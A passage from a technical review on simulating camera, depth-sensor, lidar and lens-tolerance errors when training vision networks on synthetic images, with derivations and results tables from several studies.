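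Colour correction mixes the three channels, which correlates their noise, as *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) explains. Clipping and the tone curve can then give the noise a nonzero average. For instance, a dark area can look too bright because the camera clips negative values to zero and keeps positive ones.

Noise has to be added to the raw data before the camera's processing is applied, as in *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026). Applying the electron formula directly to a finished picture is not enough, because noise models built for raw data work poorly on finished images, as *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) reports. Manufacturers rarely publish their processing, so even a simulator with an accurate sensor model has to approximate it.

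### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

Noise can help a network even if it looks nothing like a camera's. Take a linear model that predicts $w \cdot x$ for an input $x$ with label $y$. During training, add random noise $\varepsilon$ whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. The expected squared loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + 2\,(w\cdot x - y)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big].$$

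The middle term is zero because the noise averages to zero. In the last term, the products of different entries also average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x - y)^2 + s^2 \sum_i w_i^2.$$

Training with noise is therefore equivalent to training without it but with a penalty for large weights. This penalty is a form of regularisation, which makes a model less likely to fit its training data too closely. In the two-cue example, adding noise to cue 2 penalised only that cue's weight.

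Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to nonlinear networks. For a network $f$ and small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon) - y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + s^2\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + s^2\,(f(x)-y)\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The middle term penalises a network whose output changes quickly with its input. The last term could be positive or negative, but Bishop showed that it becomes negligible at the minimum of the loss. There, $f(x)$ equals the average label for $x$ apart from a correction of order $s^2$, so the last term is of order $s^4$ on average.

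The proof assumes small, zero-mean noise that is independent between inputs and equally strong in all of them. It also assumes a large dataset and a network flexible enough to output the average label for every input. Bishop derived a similar penalty, with different weights, for the cross-entropy loss common in classification. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a network that fits its training labels exactly, and points out that the penalty makes the output nearly flat around each training example. The theory does not cover strong disturbances such as PASTA's.

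Imitating a sensor is a separate reason to add noise, but the same algebra applies. If pixel $i$ has noise variance $\mu_i + \sigma_r^2$ instead of $s^2$, the linear model's penalty becomes $\sum_i w_i^2(\mu_i + \sigma_r^2)$. If real images are the renders plus exactly this noise, the noisy training loss is the expected loss on real images, so the penalty has the right strength at every pixel. Generic noise may still help, but it penalises some pixels too much and others too little. To separate the effect of imitating the sensor from the effect of adding any noise, an experiment must compare clean renders, renders with sensor noise, and renders with generic noise of similar strength.

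### Five camera effects on driving scenes

In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) added five effects, at random strengths, to images from Virtual KITTI and *Grand Theft Auto V*. Their program shifts and rescales the colour channels relative to one another (chromatic aberration), blurs the image, makes it lighter or darker, adds shot and read noise, and finally shifts the colours. The noise calculation accounts for the sensor's colour mosaic, but the program works on finished images, so it only approximates the order in which these effects occur in a real camera.

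They trained the Faster R-CNN detector on the original images plus one altered copy of each, and tested it on 1,480 real KITTI photographs. The table gives AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with about 21,000 original images in each training set.

| Change to the training images | Virtual KITTI | *Grand Theft Auto V* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 49.8 |
| Generic Gaussian noise | 57.0 | 52.0 |
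| Random colour shifts | 59.1 | 51.6 |
| All five camera effects | 62.5 | 55.9 |

Generic noise lowered one score and raised the other, while the five effects raised both. With 2,975 original images from Virtual KITTI, the effects raised the score from 54.6 to 61.9, higher than the score with 21,000 unaltered images. Each altered set contained twice as many images as its original, but the extra images can't explain this result, since the set of 21,000 was still more than three times as large.

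Carlson and colleagues also tried each effect separately on the 2,975 images. Chromatic aberration raised the score by 6.5 points, blur by 5.1, sensor noise by 4.0, colour shifts by 4.0 and exposure by 2.8. These gains add up to 22.4 points, about three times the 7.3 from all five together. The effects therefore seem to help in much the same way, as one would expect if each mainly stops the detector from relying on the exact look of rendered edges and surfaces. If each had corrected a different fault in the renders, the combined gain should have been closer to the sum.

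The comparison with generic noise doesn't rule out this explanation. The five effects together also change sharpness, colour and brightness, which noise alone doesn't. Carlson and colleagues give a score for sensor noise by itself only on the small datasets and for generic noise only on the large ones, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. They also chose the range of each effect by checking which settings gave the best detection results. If they used the same KITTI photographs to do this, the scores are somewhat inflated.

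### Simulating a whole camera

Liu, Shen and colleagues at Stanford University simulate the camera in far more detail in *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*. A traffic simulator places cars and pedestrians on a street, and a ray tracer follows light of many wavelengths through a model of each glass element in the lens. A program called ISETCam then converts the light on the sensor into electrons, voltages and digital values, using the pixel size, colour filters and noise of a chosen sensor. A companion program, ISET3d, controls the scenes and the ray tracing.

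Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes*, compared simulated images with photographs from a Google Pixel 4a phone. They built a box with one red wall and one green wall, measured its lamp and surfaces, and photographed it. The simulated raw images closely matched the real ones in blur, depth of field and noise. The colours matched to within about 9% after a correction for light and charge leaking between neighbouring pixels.

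The lens model predicted a brightness fall-off of about 60% towards the corners, but the real camera's was about 70%. Lyu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the microscopic lenses on top of the sensor, which the manufacturer's lens model leaves out. They used the measured fall-off in their later tests. They compared only raw data because the phone's processing is proprietary. A model of one lens design also can't reproduce the differences in blur that production errors cause between individual cameras.

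It is harder to tell how much this accuracy helps a network. Networks trained on the group's ISETAuto images had done better than those trained on Synscapes, but the two datasets show different streets and cars, so the camera model may not be the reason. A direct test would train networks on the same scenes rendered with and without the lens and sensor model.

In the closest available experiment, Liu and colleagues rendered the ISETAuto scenes with four pixel sizes on a sensor of fixed area, so smaller pixels gave a more detailed picture. They trained a detector on each version and tested it on real photographs.

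| Simulated pixel width | AP on KITTI | AP on BDD | AP on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 micrometres | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.575 |
| 3 micrometres | 0.574 | 0.444 | 0.547 |
| 4.5 micrometres | 0.583 | 0.409 | 0.530 |
| 6 micrometres | 0.572 | 0.360 | 0.450 |

The best pixel size for KITTI was 4.5 micrometres, close to the 4.65 micrometres of KITTI's real camera. The match is encouraging, but the scores for 3, 4.5 and 6 micrometres differ by about as much as those from repeated training runs. Pixel size mattered much more on Cityscapes, which has the largest images of the three datasets and where the smallest pixels worked best. The effect probably comes more from image detail than from noise, since larger pixels collect more light and therefore have a better signal-to-noise ratio.

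In tests with simulated images only, the colour mosaic lowered detection scores at 8 bits but not at 10. A detector trained and tested on raw 8-bit mosaics scored 0.375, and demosaicing raised this to 0.80. At 10 bits, the detector scored 0.79 without demosaicing. A detector trained on raw 8-bit mosaics scored just 0.097 on 10-bit ones. The simulated exposure was set for the bright part of the scene, which left cars in shadow within the lowest 30 or so grey levels, where the coarse steps of an 8-bit sensor lose the most detail.

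*Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) notes that random changes to training images make networks less sensitive to differences between cameras. This helps a developer who needs one network for many cameras, but it could hide the differences that a camera designer wants to measure.

### Measured effects against generic ones

Two experiments from late 2026 used real images to compare measured sensor effects with simpler ones. In *Synthetic-to-Real ViT-Based Pose Estimation of a Noncooperative UAV*, Srinivas, Acharla and colleagues (2026) estimated a drone's orientation from infrared images. They trained a network on 100,000 white silhouettes on a black background and tested it on 77,077 real images of a 3D-printed model.

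With unaltered silhouettes, the average error was 34.3°. Generic blur, noise and small changes in brightness and contrast lowered it to 28.4°. For a third version, Srinivas and colleagues measured one unlabelled real image and copied the uneven brightness of the object's body, its gradual edges and its faint halo. The error fell to 19.2°, even though this version had about a seventh as much pixel noise as the generic one.

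Adding more generic noise to the silhouettes would not have helped, because it varied independently from pixel to pixel and couldn't imitate broad patches of light and dark on the drone. Srinivas and colleagues treat these patches as an effect of the sensor, but some of them probably come from light reflecting unevenly off the model, which an ordinary 3D renderer would have reproduced. The result therefore supports matching measurements, but the camera may account for only part of the gain.

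Mergaert, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A 3D Simulator for Passive SPAD Imaging*, isolated the sensor's effect much better. Their camera uses single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs), pixels that register individual photons. It also registers false detections in darkness (dark counts), and a detection in one pixel sometimes triggers its neighbour (crosstalk). They trained the same classifier on rendered handwritten digits with different parts of the noise model switched off, then tested it on 64 real printed digits in very dim light (one lux is roughly the light of a candle a metre away). The table shows how many real digits each classifier recognised.

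| Noise in the training images | 1.85 lux | 0.40 lux | 0.15 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sensor model | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| No crosstalk | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| Equal dark-count rate in every pixel | 60 | 61 | 47 |
| No dark counts | 55 | 40 | 21 |
| Shot noise only | 55 | 44 | 24 |

At the lowest light level, the full model gave more than twice as many correct answers as shot noise alone. The difference of 36 digits is too large to be chance, though differences of two or three could be. Each classifier recognised between 61 and 64 simulated digits with the kind of noise it was trained on, so the simulated scores did not predict this difference.

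Most of the improvement came from adding dark counts, probably because they are so frequent. At an average rate of 959 per second, each pixel collects about one false count in every 1-millisecond image. Shot noise alone leaves unlit areas completely black, so the classifier never learns to find a digit against a speckled background. Giving every pixel the same rate worked well until the light was very dim, when pixels with unusually high rates probably began to hide the digits. Ordinary cameras usually have far fewer dark counts, so the sizes of these gains won't carry over to them directly.

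Work with ordinary cameras in low light supports the same conclusion. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) describes darkening bright photographs of pedestrians to imitate real dark ones. Adding realistic noise to the raw data brought a person detector's scores on these images closer to its scores on real dark images than a simpler darkening method did. *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) compares detectors trained with several kinds of synthetic noise, and its own noise model gave the best results on very noisy real frames.

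In the cowpea project, a search for realistic camera settings found that imitating JPEG compression reduced the measured difference between rendered and real images more than any other step, followed by white balance, noise and sharpening. The search measured image statistics, not detection accuracy, but it suggests that simulating a camera only up to the sensor can leave out an important source of the difference.

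### When noise should matter

The noise model predicts where simulated sensor noise should help, although few experiments test these predictions directly. Suppose a scratch reflects 5% less light than the paint around it. In bright light, at 10,000 electrons per pixel, the scratch lowers the count by 500 electrons, five times the noise. In dim light, at 100 electrons per pixel, it lowers the count by 5, about half the noise. A detector trained on clean renders can learn to recognise the scratch from a single pixel, which would fail in dim light. If the scratch is 40 pixels long, averaging along it reduces the noise to about a third of the signal, but the detector needs to learn this only if its training images are noisy.

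Shrinking an image averages out some of its noise before the network processes it. If software reduces an image fourfold in each direction, each new pixel combines 16 old ones, and the signal-to-noise ratio of the 100-electron pixel rises from about 10 to 38. Lens blur shrinks too, from two pixels wide to half a pixel. Noise and blur should therefore matter little for large objects in bright, heavily reduced images. This fits Tobin and colleagues' webcam experiment, where leaving out the noise made almost no difference. Mergaert and colleagues' results also fit the prediction about light, since the advantage of the full sensor model over shot noise alone shrank from 36 digits at 0.15 lux to 7 at 1.85 lux.

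Carlson and colleagues' driving results fit less well. KITTI's photographs show streets in daylight, where sensor noise should be weak, yet simulated noise alone raised the score by 4 points. Small, distant cars may explain some of the gain, since they cover few pixels and Carlson and colleagues noticed that their method found more of them. The rest probably comes from regularisation, in which case the noise needn't resemble a camera's.

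Too much noise can remove useful information. If a well-lit inspection camera has 1% noise but a developer adds 10% to the renders, a scratch with 5% contrast becomes hard to see in the training images. The network may learn to ignore a mark that the real camera records clearly.

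## Matching the noise of depth sensors

Each pixel of a depth image holds a distance instead of a colour. A renderer computes that distance exactly, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that robot simulators usually output it without the errors of real depth cameras. Those errors depend on how the camera measures distance.

### How a depth camera measures distance

A structured-light camera projects a known pattern, such as a field of infrared dots, and photographs it from a few centimetres to the side. The nearer a surface is, the further the dots on it appear to shift sideways. If the projector and the camera are a distance $b$ apart, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $d$ is the shift in pixels (the disparity), similar triangles give the distance

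$$z = \frac{fb}{d}.$$

Active stereo cameras, such as Intel's RealSense D415, use the same formula but measure the shift between images from two infrared cameras. The dots they project only add texture to blank surfaces so that the two images can be matched.

A small error $\sigma_d$ in the shift causes a depth error of

$$\sigma_z = \left|\frac{dz}{dd}\right|\sigma_d = \frac{z^2}{fb}\,\sigma_d.$$

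*Enhancement of 3D Camera Synthetic Training Data with Noise Models* (Osvaldová, Gajdošech and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula with an extra constant for the way a device scales disparity internally. Doubling the distance quadruples the depth error. For example, with a focal length of 600 pixels, a separation of 7.5 cm and a matching error of 0.1 pixels, the shift is 45 pixels and the depth error 2.2 mm at 1 m, while at 2 m the shift is 22.5 pixels and the depth error 8.9 mm.

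A time-of-flight camera sends out light whose brightness rises and falls millions of times a second, and measures how far the returning wave lags behind. A lag of $\varphi$ radians at modulation frequency $f_m$ corresponds to a distance of $z = c\varphi/(4\pi f_m)$, where $c$ is the speed of light. At 20 MHz, an error of one degree in the lag changes the measured distance by about 2 cm, whatever the distance. Depth noise can still grow with distance, because less light comes back and the lag becomes harder to measure.

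### Why the errors are not plain pixel noise

The simplest noise model adds an independent, normally distributed error to every depth value, but real errors have more structure. A structured-light or stereo camera matches small patches of the image, and a patch at the edge of an object also covers some background, so the recorded outline is ragged. Next to the object there is often a strip that the projector can't light or that only one camera can see, which leaves a hole in the depth image.

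Depth errors also depend on the surface material. *PRISM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) separates missing values from wrong ones. Polished metal reflects the light away like a mirror, which tends to leave missing values, while glass and translucent plastic bend or scatter it, which tends to give a wrong distance. Sunlight, other depth cameras, and the camera's own light arriving indirectly via a shiny surface can also interfere with the measurement. Time-of-flight cameras have a further error called wiggling, which rises and falls periodically with distance because the real light wave doesn't quite have the shape the calculation assumes.

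A network can average out noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, but averaging doesn't fill holes in the depth image or correct a surface that the camera measures as 3 cm too far away at every pixel. Training with only independent noise may therefore prepare a network for just the easiest of these errors.

### Measuring the noise of three cameras

Osvaldová and colleagues measured two kinds of noise by photographing a flat white card with Microsoft's Kinect v1 and v2 and Photoneo's MotionCam-3D, an industrial scanner. They let each camera warm up for an hour because its readings drift with temperature. They then set the card at various distances and angles and took up to 200 depth images of each arrangement.

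Lateral noise shifts a point sideways within the image. They measured it by fitting a straight line to the recorded edge of the card and calculating how far the edge pixels were from the line. Axial noise shifts a point towards or away from the camera. They measured it as the scatter of the depth values around a smoothed version of the card, which wasn't perfectly flat. They then fitted polynomials of up to second degree in distance and angle to the results. For a card directly facing the camera, the polynomials give the following standard deviations.

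| Camera | Method | Lateral noise at 1 m (pixels) | Axial noise at 1 m (mm) | Axial noise at 1.5 m (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinect v1 | Structured light | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.96 |
| Kinect v2 | Time of flight | 0.33 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| MotionCam-3D | Structured light | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The axial noise of Kinect v1 grows by a factor of 2.26 between the two distances, close to the 2.25 that the square law predicts. The noise of Kinect v2 hardly changes. The curve for MotionCam-3D rises about eightfold. It also has a minimum near 0.8 m, which the physical formula does not, so the polynomial probably describes this camera poorly at close range.

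Lateral noise stayed roughly constant in pixels, so in millimetres it grew in proportion to distance. Tilting the card mostly affected how many points were missing. At steep angles, Kinect v1 and MotionCam-3D captured too little of the card to measure. The polynomials describe only the points that a camera recorded, so a simulator can't use them to place the holes.

### How much noise to add

Osvaldová and colleagues then tested whether the measurements improve training. They 3D-printed five copies of the Stanford Armadillo figurine and took 55 real scans of them among block-shaped objects, using three variants of MotionCam-3D at distances of about 0.7, 1 and 1.5 m. The task was to mark the pixels that belong to a figurine. They trained on 180 rendered scans and 10 real ones, used another 20 real scans to choose the best checkpoint from each training run, and tested on the remaining 25.

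They multiplied the measured noise by a factor $M$, where $M = 0$ means no added noise and $M = 1$ means the measured amount. They trained a network at each of 17 values of $M$, spaced 0.25 apart. The average IoU on the test scans was highest at $M = 1.25$ and lowest at $M = 1.75$, with a second peak at $M = 2$.

In a distant scan, the network trained without added noise mistook rough, noisy surfaces for the figurine, while the one trained at 1.25 did not. From 1.5 upwards, the networks missed fine detail in close scans and found only the larger parts of the figurine. The network trained at 2 did better on distant scans, where interference is stronger, and Osvaldová and colleagues connect the second peak with this improvement.

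That can't explain why 1.75 did so badly. The training images at 1.75 and 2 are nearly alike, yet 1.75 gave the worst score and 2 gave a peak. Chance differences between training runs are a likely cause, since each level has only one reported result. If chance can separate 1.75 from 2, it can also put 1.25 ahead of 1 or 1.5, especially when the test has only 25 scans and the winner is the best of 17 networks.

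The training set included real scans, so even the network without added noise was trained on ten examples of real noise, and training stopped when each network did best on real scans. The experiment therefore doesn't measure zero-shot transfer, and simulated noise might matter more if no real scans were used. The added noise also didn't include missing points or vary with the angle of the surface.

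Osvaldová and colleagues suggest that slightly too much noise works best because the excess stands in for errors they didn't model. This is arithmetically plausible, since the variances of independent errors add. Unmodelled noise 0.75 times as strong as the measured noise would bring the total to $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$ times the measured level. But the unmodelled errors include holes and interference, which extra jitter can't reproduce. Slightly more noise than measured is a reasonable place to start a search, though it isn't an established optimum, even for this camera, because the best level also depends on how many of the scans come from far away.

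*Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence on the amount of noise. The researchers varied the noise in simulated infrared images, computed depth from those images, and trained three methods that estimate an object's position and rotation. The table gives the percentage of estimates on 504 real depth images that were within 10° and 10 mm of the truth.

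| Infrared noise, relative to the measured level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVN3D | 61.7 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 60.7 | 46.2 |
| Frustum PointNets | 41.3 | 42.7 | 42.4 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 37.0 |
| SegICP | 63.3 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 62.7 | 21.6 |

Noise levels from a tenth to three times the measured level gave nearly the same result, and only the tenfold level did serious harm. All three methods showed this pattern, so chance is a less likely explanation. The pattern may not hold for noise on the depth values themselves, because stereo matching compares whole patches, which averages out some of the infrared noise. Zhang and colleagues also added random noise and zeros to the depth images during training, so even the first column isn't noise-free.

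### Simulating the measurement itself

Zhang and colleagues' simulator doesn't add depth errors to a perfect image. It copies the way an active stereo camera works, and the errors follow:

1. Search for material settings, such as roughness and transparency, that make renders of each object match photographs of it.
2. Ray-trace the scene under the camera's dot pattern, once for each infrared camera.
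3. Add the noise of the real infrared cameras to both images.
4. Match the two images to compute depth, with the kind of algorithm that real depth cameras use.

Much of the simulated pattern passes through a glass bottle or scatters, so the matching fails and the depth image has a hole about where a real sensor's image would have one.

They compared this with training on perfect depth and with a simpler stereo simulation, which also matches two images but renders them without ray tracing. *Bridging the Realism Gap for CAD-Based Visual Recognition* (Planche, 2019) describes a simulator of this simpler kind, DepthSynth. The 17 test objects included metal and transparent ones. The detector's score is mAP50, and the other scores are again percentages within 10° and 10 mm.

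| Training depth | Detector | PVN3D | Frustum PointNets | SegICP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.730 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Stereo simulation without ray tracing | 0.942 | 54.1 | 40.9 | 55.7 |
| Stereo simulation with ray tracing | 0.977 | 63.4 | 43.3 | 65.5 |

Most of the improvement came just from simulating stereo matching. For PVN3D, ray tracing added 12 points on everyday objects, many of them shiny or transparent, and 7 on matte 3D-printed ones.

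The search for materials, which took up to an hour per object, mattered less. Random material settings lowered PVN3D's score by about one point and made no consistent difference to Frustum PointNets. SegICP's score fell by anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points, depending on the random draw.

### Simple noise against full simulation

Zhang and colleagues' grasping test shows how well simple noise works without sensor simulation. They trained robot controllers on perfect depth and on two kinds of simulated stereo depth, adding Gaussian noise and random zeros in every case. A real arm picked up the object in 49 of 80 attempts after training on perfect depth with this noise, 55 with the simpler stereo simulation, and 77 with the full, ray-traced one. With simple noise alone, the arm picked up a tennis ball in all 10 attempts but a shiny golden ball in only 3 of 10. With full simulation, it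 picked up the golden ball all 10 times.

Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison with six tasks on two real robot arms. Their own method, PRISM, describes the simulated sensor's output at each pixel as

$$D = (1 - M)\,(D_{\text{sim}} + R),$$

where $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the perfect depth, $M$ is 1 where the value is missing and 0 elsewhere, and $R$ is the error in the distance. One network predicts $M$ from the rendered colour image and the perfect depth, and a diffusion model generates $R$. Both learned from 45,000 pairs of real and simulated depth images. The success rates are averages over three types of robot controller.

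| Training depth | Success on real robots |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 38.9% |
| Perfect, plus random noise, random holes and eroded edges | 53.4% |
| DepthSynth | 64.9% |
| Ray-traced active stereo | 78.2% |
| PRISM | 92.1% |

Liang and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' ray-traced simulator, so a second group has confirmed its advantage over simple noise. They had matched the random noise to the overall strength of real noise, which suggests that the random noise fell short because its errors were in the wrong places. PRISM's lead over ray tracing is less surprising, since PRISM learned from thousands of real depth images.

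Simple noise worked nearly as well as the more realistic methods on the easiest task. With one of the controllers, the arm put a metal can on a plate in an average of 18.7 of 20 attempts with simple noise, against 20 with the other methods. For putting bread into a microwave with a see-through door, the averages were 3.7 with simple noise, 10.3 with ray tracing and 16.7 with PRISM.

Learned noise can also distort the shapes in a depth image. In *DiffuDepGrasp* (2025), a real robot's success rate at grasping familiar objects was 97.5% when its controller trained on exact simulated depth with noise from a diffusion model applied to it, but 58.5% when the controller trained directly on the diffusion model's depth images.

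In *StereoEngine*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two robot controllers on simulated 3D points with 4 mm of Gaussian noise added. Both controllers failed in all 20 attempts at each of three tasks, and changing the strength of the noise brought no meaningful improvement. Chen and colleagues blame the lack of holes and edge errors in the simulated noise. Controllers trained on generated pairs of stereo images succeeded in 7 to 15 of 20 attempts, but they used a different type of input as well as different noise, so this isn't a fair comparison of noise models.

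### Where perfect depth was good enough

Lu and Tian (2026), in *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner*, found no such advantage for a drone that plans its path from a depth image. On real recordings, they saw no noticeable gain over perfect depth from simulated stereo matching, eroded edges, holes or added noise, though they give no scores.

To find the cause of the remaining collisions, Lu and Tian then checked the planned paths against both the true obstacles and those in the camera's depth image. The paths hit the obstacles in the depth image far less often. The network was avoiding what the image contained, but the camera placed distant obstacles too far away. Random noise with an average of zero doesn't reproduce an error that is always in the same direction. They chose not to train on this sensor-specific error, which they treat as a fault for the perception system to fix.

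The difference from the robot arms may be due to the precision required. A drone can pass a tree with room to spare, while a gripper that is a centimetre off may knock a bottle over. Even so, simple noise sometimes helps moving robots a lot. *DAWN* (2026), a paper on a four-legged robot, cites work by Sun and colleagues in which eight kinds of change to the depth images raised the success rate by 56 percentage points.

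For four-legged robots, *Parkour in the Wild* (2025) rejects simulated stereo matching as impractical and instead adds structured noise that imitates its errors. The simulator shrinks each depth image to 48 by 32 pixels, disturbs the edges, and cuts out patches that change slowly from frame to frame, as real holes do. It also blurs the result, and the robot shrinks and blurs its real images in the same way. This removes fine differences between simulated and real images, but also removes detail that a gripper would probably need. *ADEPT* (2025), also on robots that drive or walk over rough ground, simulates the matching by rendering an infrared pair, adding noise and computing depth from the two images.

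### Lidar and photon-counting detectors

Lidar scans a scene with laser light and records a point only if enough light returns. Suppose a photon-counting lidar receives 8 photons on average from a wall at 20 m. The returning light falls with the square of the distance, so the lidar receives 2 on average if the wall is at 40 m. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of receiving none is 0.03% at 20 m and 13.5% at 40 m. For a wall that reflects a quarter as much light, the chance is 13.5% at 20 m. Missing points are therefore more common on distant and dark surfaces, and a simulator that deletes points uniformly at random doesn't reproduce this pattern even if it deletes the right number.

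Simulating the detector in full can take too long. Grau, Plack and colleagues (2022), in *Occlusion Fields*, train networks to reconstruct objects hidden around a corner from laser light that bounces off a wall. They tried a detailed simulator of the photon-counting detector, but it needed seconds to minutes per measurement. At ten seconds each, one of their sets of 40,000 training scenes would take almost five days, and at a minute each, four weeks. They used a short formula instead:

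$$y \sim \text{Poisson}(C\,m + B),$$

where $m$ is the ideal signal, $C$ sets its strength and $B$ is a random background level, the same throughout a measurement. Grau and colleagues show reconstructions from real recordings but no scores, and suspect that the simplified noise affected them. A single background level is much like the equal dark-count rate in Mergaert and colleagues' experiment with dimly lit digits, which did clear harm only at the lowest light level.

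## Simulating manufacturing and assembly errors in optics

Sensor noise changes with every exposure, so a camera can average some of it out over several frames. But a slightly off-centre lens element blurs every picture the camera takes, and the blur differs from camera to camera.

Lens simulations usually start from the design file, which describes the nominal lens, with every surface in exactly the right place. Manufacturing and assembly errors mean that almost no camera sold contains that exact lens. If a lens has five elements and each has four independent, normally distributed errors, the chance that all 20 errors are smaller than one standard deviation is $0.683^{20}$, or about one in 2,000. A network trained on the nominal lens's blur is therefore used with a somewhat different lens in every camera. Tolerance modelling accounts for this variation by drawing new errors at random during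 training.

### What each error does to the blur

In *Tolerance-Aware Deep Optics*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulate four common errors. The table gives the limit they set for each error and the error's main effect on the point spread function (PSF).

| Error | What is wrong | Limit | Main effect on the PSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentring | The element sits too far to one side | 0.04 mm | A comet-shaped tail (coma), even in the middle of the picture |
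| Tilt | The element leans | 0.05° | One side of the picture goes out of focus, and spots stretch into short lines (astigmatism) |
| Central thickness | The element is too thick or too thin | 0.04 mm | The spot grows evenly in all directions |
| Curvature | A surface is too flat or too round | 0.3% | The focal length changes, which also enlarges the spot |

In a perfectly built lens, the shape of the PSF depends only on distance from the centre of the image, while its orientation also depends on direction from the centre. Thickness and curvature errors preserve this symmetry, but decentring and tilt break it, so the top left corner can be sharper than the bottom right.

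Small manufacturing errors can blur a point of light across several pixels. If thickness errors move the focus of an f/2.8 lens by 0.04 mm, the point becomes a disc $0.04/2.8 \approx 0.014$ mm wide, which is almost five pixels on a sensor with 3-micrometre pixels.

Tilting a spherical surface has the same effect as decentring it, because a sphere is symmetric about its centre of curvature and both errors move that centre sideways. For example, tilting a surface with a 22 mm radius by 0.05° about its front point is equivalent to decentring it by $22 \times \sin 0.05° = 0.019$ mm.

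### From a random draw to a training image

A simulator with tolerance modelling repeats five steps:

1. Draw a set of errors for every lens element.
2. Trace rays from points in the scene through the perturbed lens to get the PSF for each part of the picture.
3. Blur a sharp image with the PSF.
4. Add sensor noise.
5. Update the network's weights as usual.

Dai and colleagues treat each limit as three standard deviations of a normal distribution. The limit for decentring is 0.04 mm, so the standard deviation is $0.04/3 = 0.013$ mm. If the program draws 1.2 standard deviations for the horizontal direction and −0.5 for the vertical, the element moves 0.016 mm to the right and 0.007 mm down. About one draw in 370 exceeds the limit, and the program replaces that draw with the limit.

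Moving an element inside a ray tracer is awkward, so the program moves the ray the opposite way. For a ray that starts at $P$ and travels in direction $d$, it computes

$$P' = R\,(P + \Delta T), \qquad d' = R\,d,$$

where $\Delta T$ is the shift and $R$ the rotation. It finds where the new ray meets the surface, allowing for the curvature error, bends the ray by Snell's law of refraction, and then undoes the shift and rotation. Every operation has a derivative. The training program can therefore calculate how the final error depends on the shape of each surface, and improve the lens as well as the network.

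Each training step uses 64 draws. To save computing time, the program traces each draw for only one of 64 regions of the picture and uses the resulting PSF to blur one small training image. Dai and colleagues checked the ray tracing against Zemax, a commercial lens design program, on a classic three-element lens, and the spot sizes agreed to within a micrometre. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the assumed errors match those of any factory.

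### Designing the lens and the network together

Dai and colleagues' network restores a sharp picture from a blurred one. They tried two lenses, Lens 1 with three elements and Lens 2 with five. They first optimised each lens together with its network assuming perfect manufacture, then continued with random errors. They tested both versions on 100 randomly drawn sets of errors, each representing one manufactured unit, and computed the PSNR of the restored images.

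| PSNR in decibels | Lens 1, trained without errors | Lens 1, trained with errors | Lens 2, trained without errors | Lens 2, trained with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 29.25 | 29.61 | 25.75 | 28.08 |
| Exceeded by 90% of units | 24.30 | 26.26 | 21.94 | 24.84 |
| Exceeded by 50% of units | 29.15 | 30.47 | 26.40 | 28.55 |
| Exceeded by 10% of units | 33.82 | 31.19 | 30.66 | 30.13 |

Training with errors mainly made the units more alike. The worst units improved by 2 to 3 decibels, while the best tenth got worse, slightly for Lens 2 and by 2.6 decibels for Lens 1. This would help a manufacturer who must scrap every camera below a fixed standard, but not one who picks the best units to sell as a more expensive camera, since those units would be worse.

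The average gain for Lens 1 is 0.36 decibels. Its units vary so much that two averages over 100 separate draws could differ by about 0.4 decibels by chance, so this gain is uncertain unless both versions had the same draws. The gain of 2.33 decibels for Lens 2 is far too large to be due to chance.

Nearly all of the gain for Lens 2 depended on changing the lens and the network together. When Dai and colleagues used random errors to train only the network, the average rose from 25.75 to 25.94, and when they changed only the lens, it fell to 22.06.

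A small calculation suggests why the network can do so little alone. Take one level of fine detail, and suppose that the nominal lens passes half of its contrast. A network trained on that lens learns to double it. Now suppose that manufactured units pass 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 of the contrast, equally often. Doubling restores the detail to 0.6, 1.0 or 1.4 of its true strength, so some units still look blurred and others get harsh edges. If a unit passes a share $h$ and the network multiplies by $g$, the squared error is $(1 - gh)^2$. Its average over units is smallest at

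$$g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{\mathbb{E}[h^2]}.$$

| Lens | Contrast passed by three units | Network trained on | Multiplier | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | Nominal unit | 2.00 | 0.107 |
| Sharper | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | All three units | 1.81 | 0.096 |
| Blurrier but steadier | 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | All three units | 2.47 | 0.010 |

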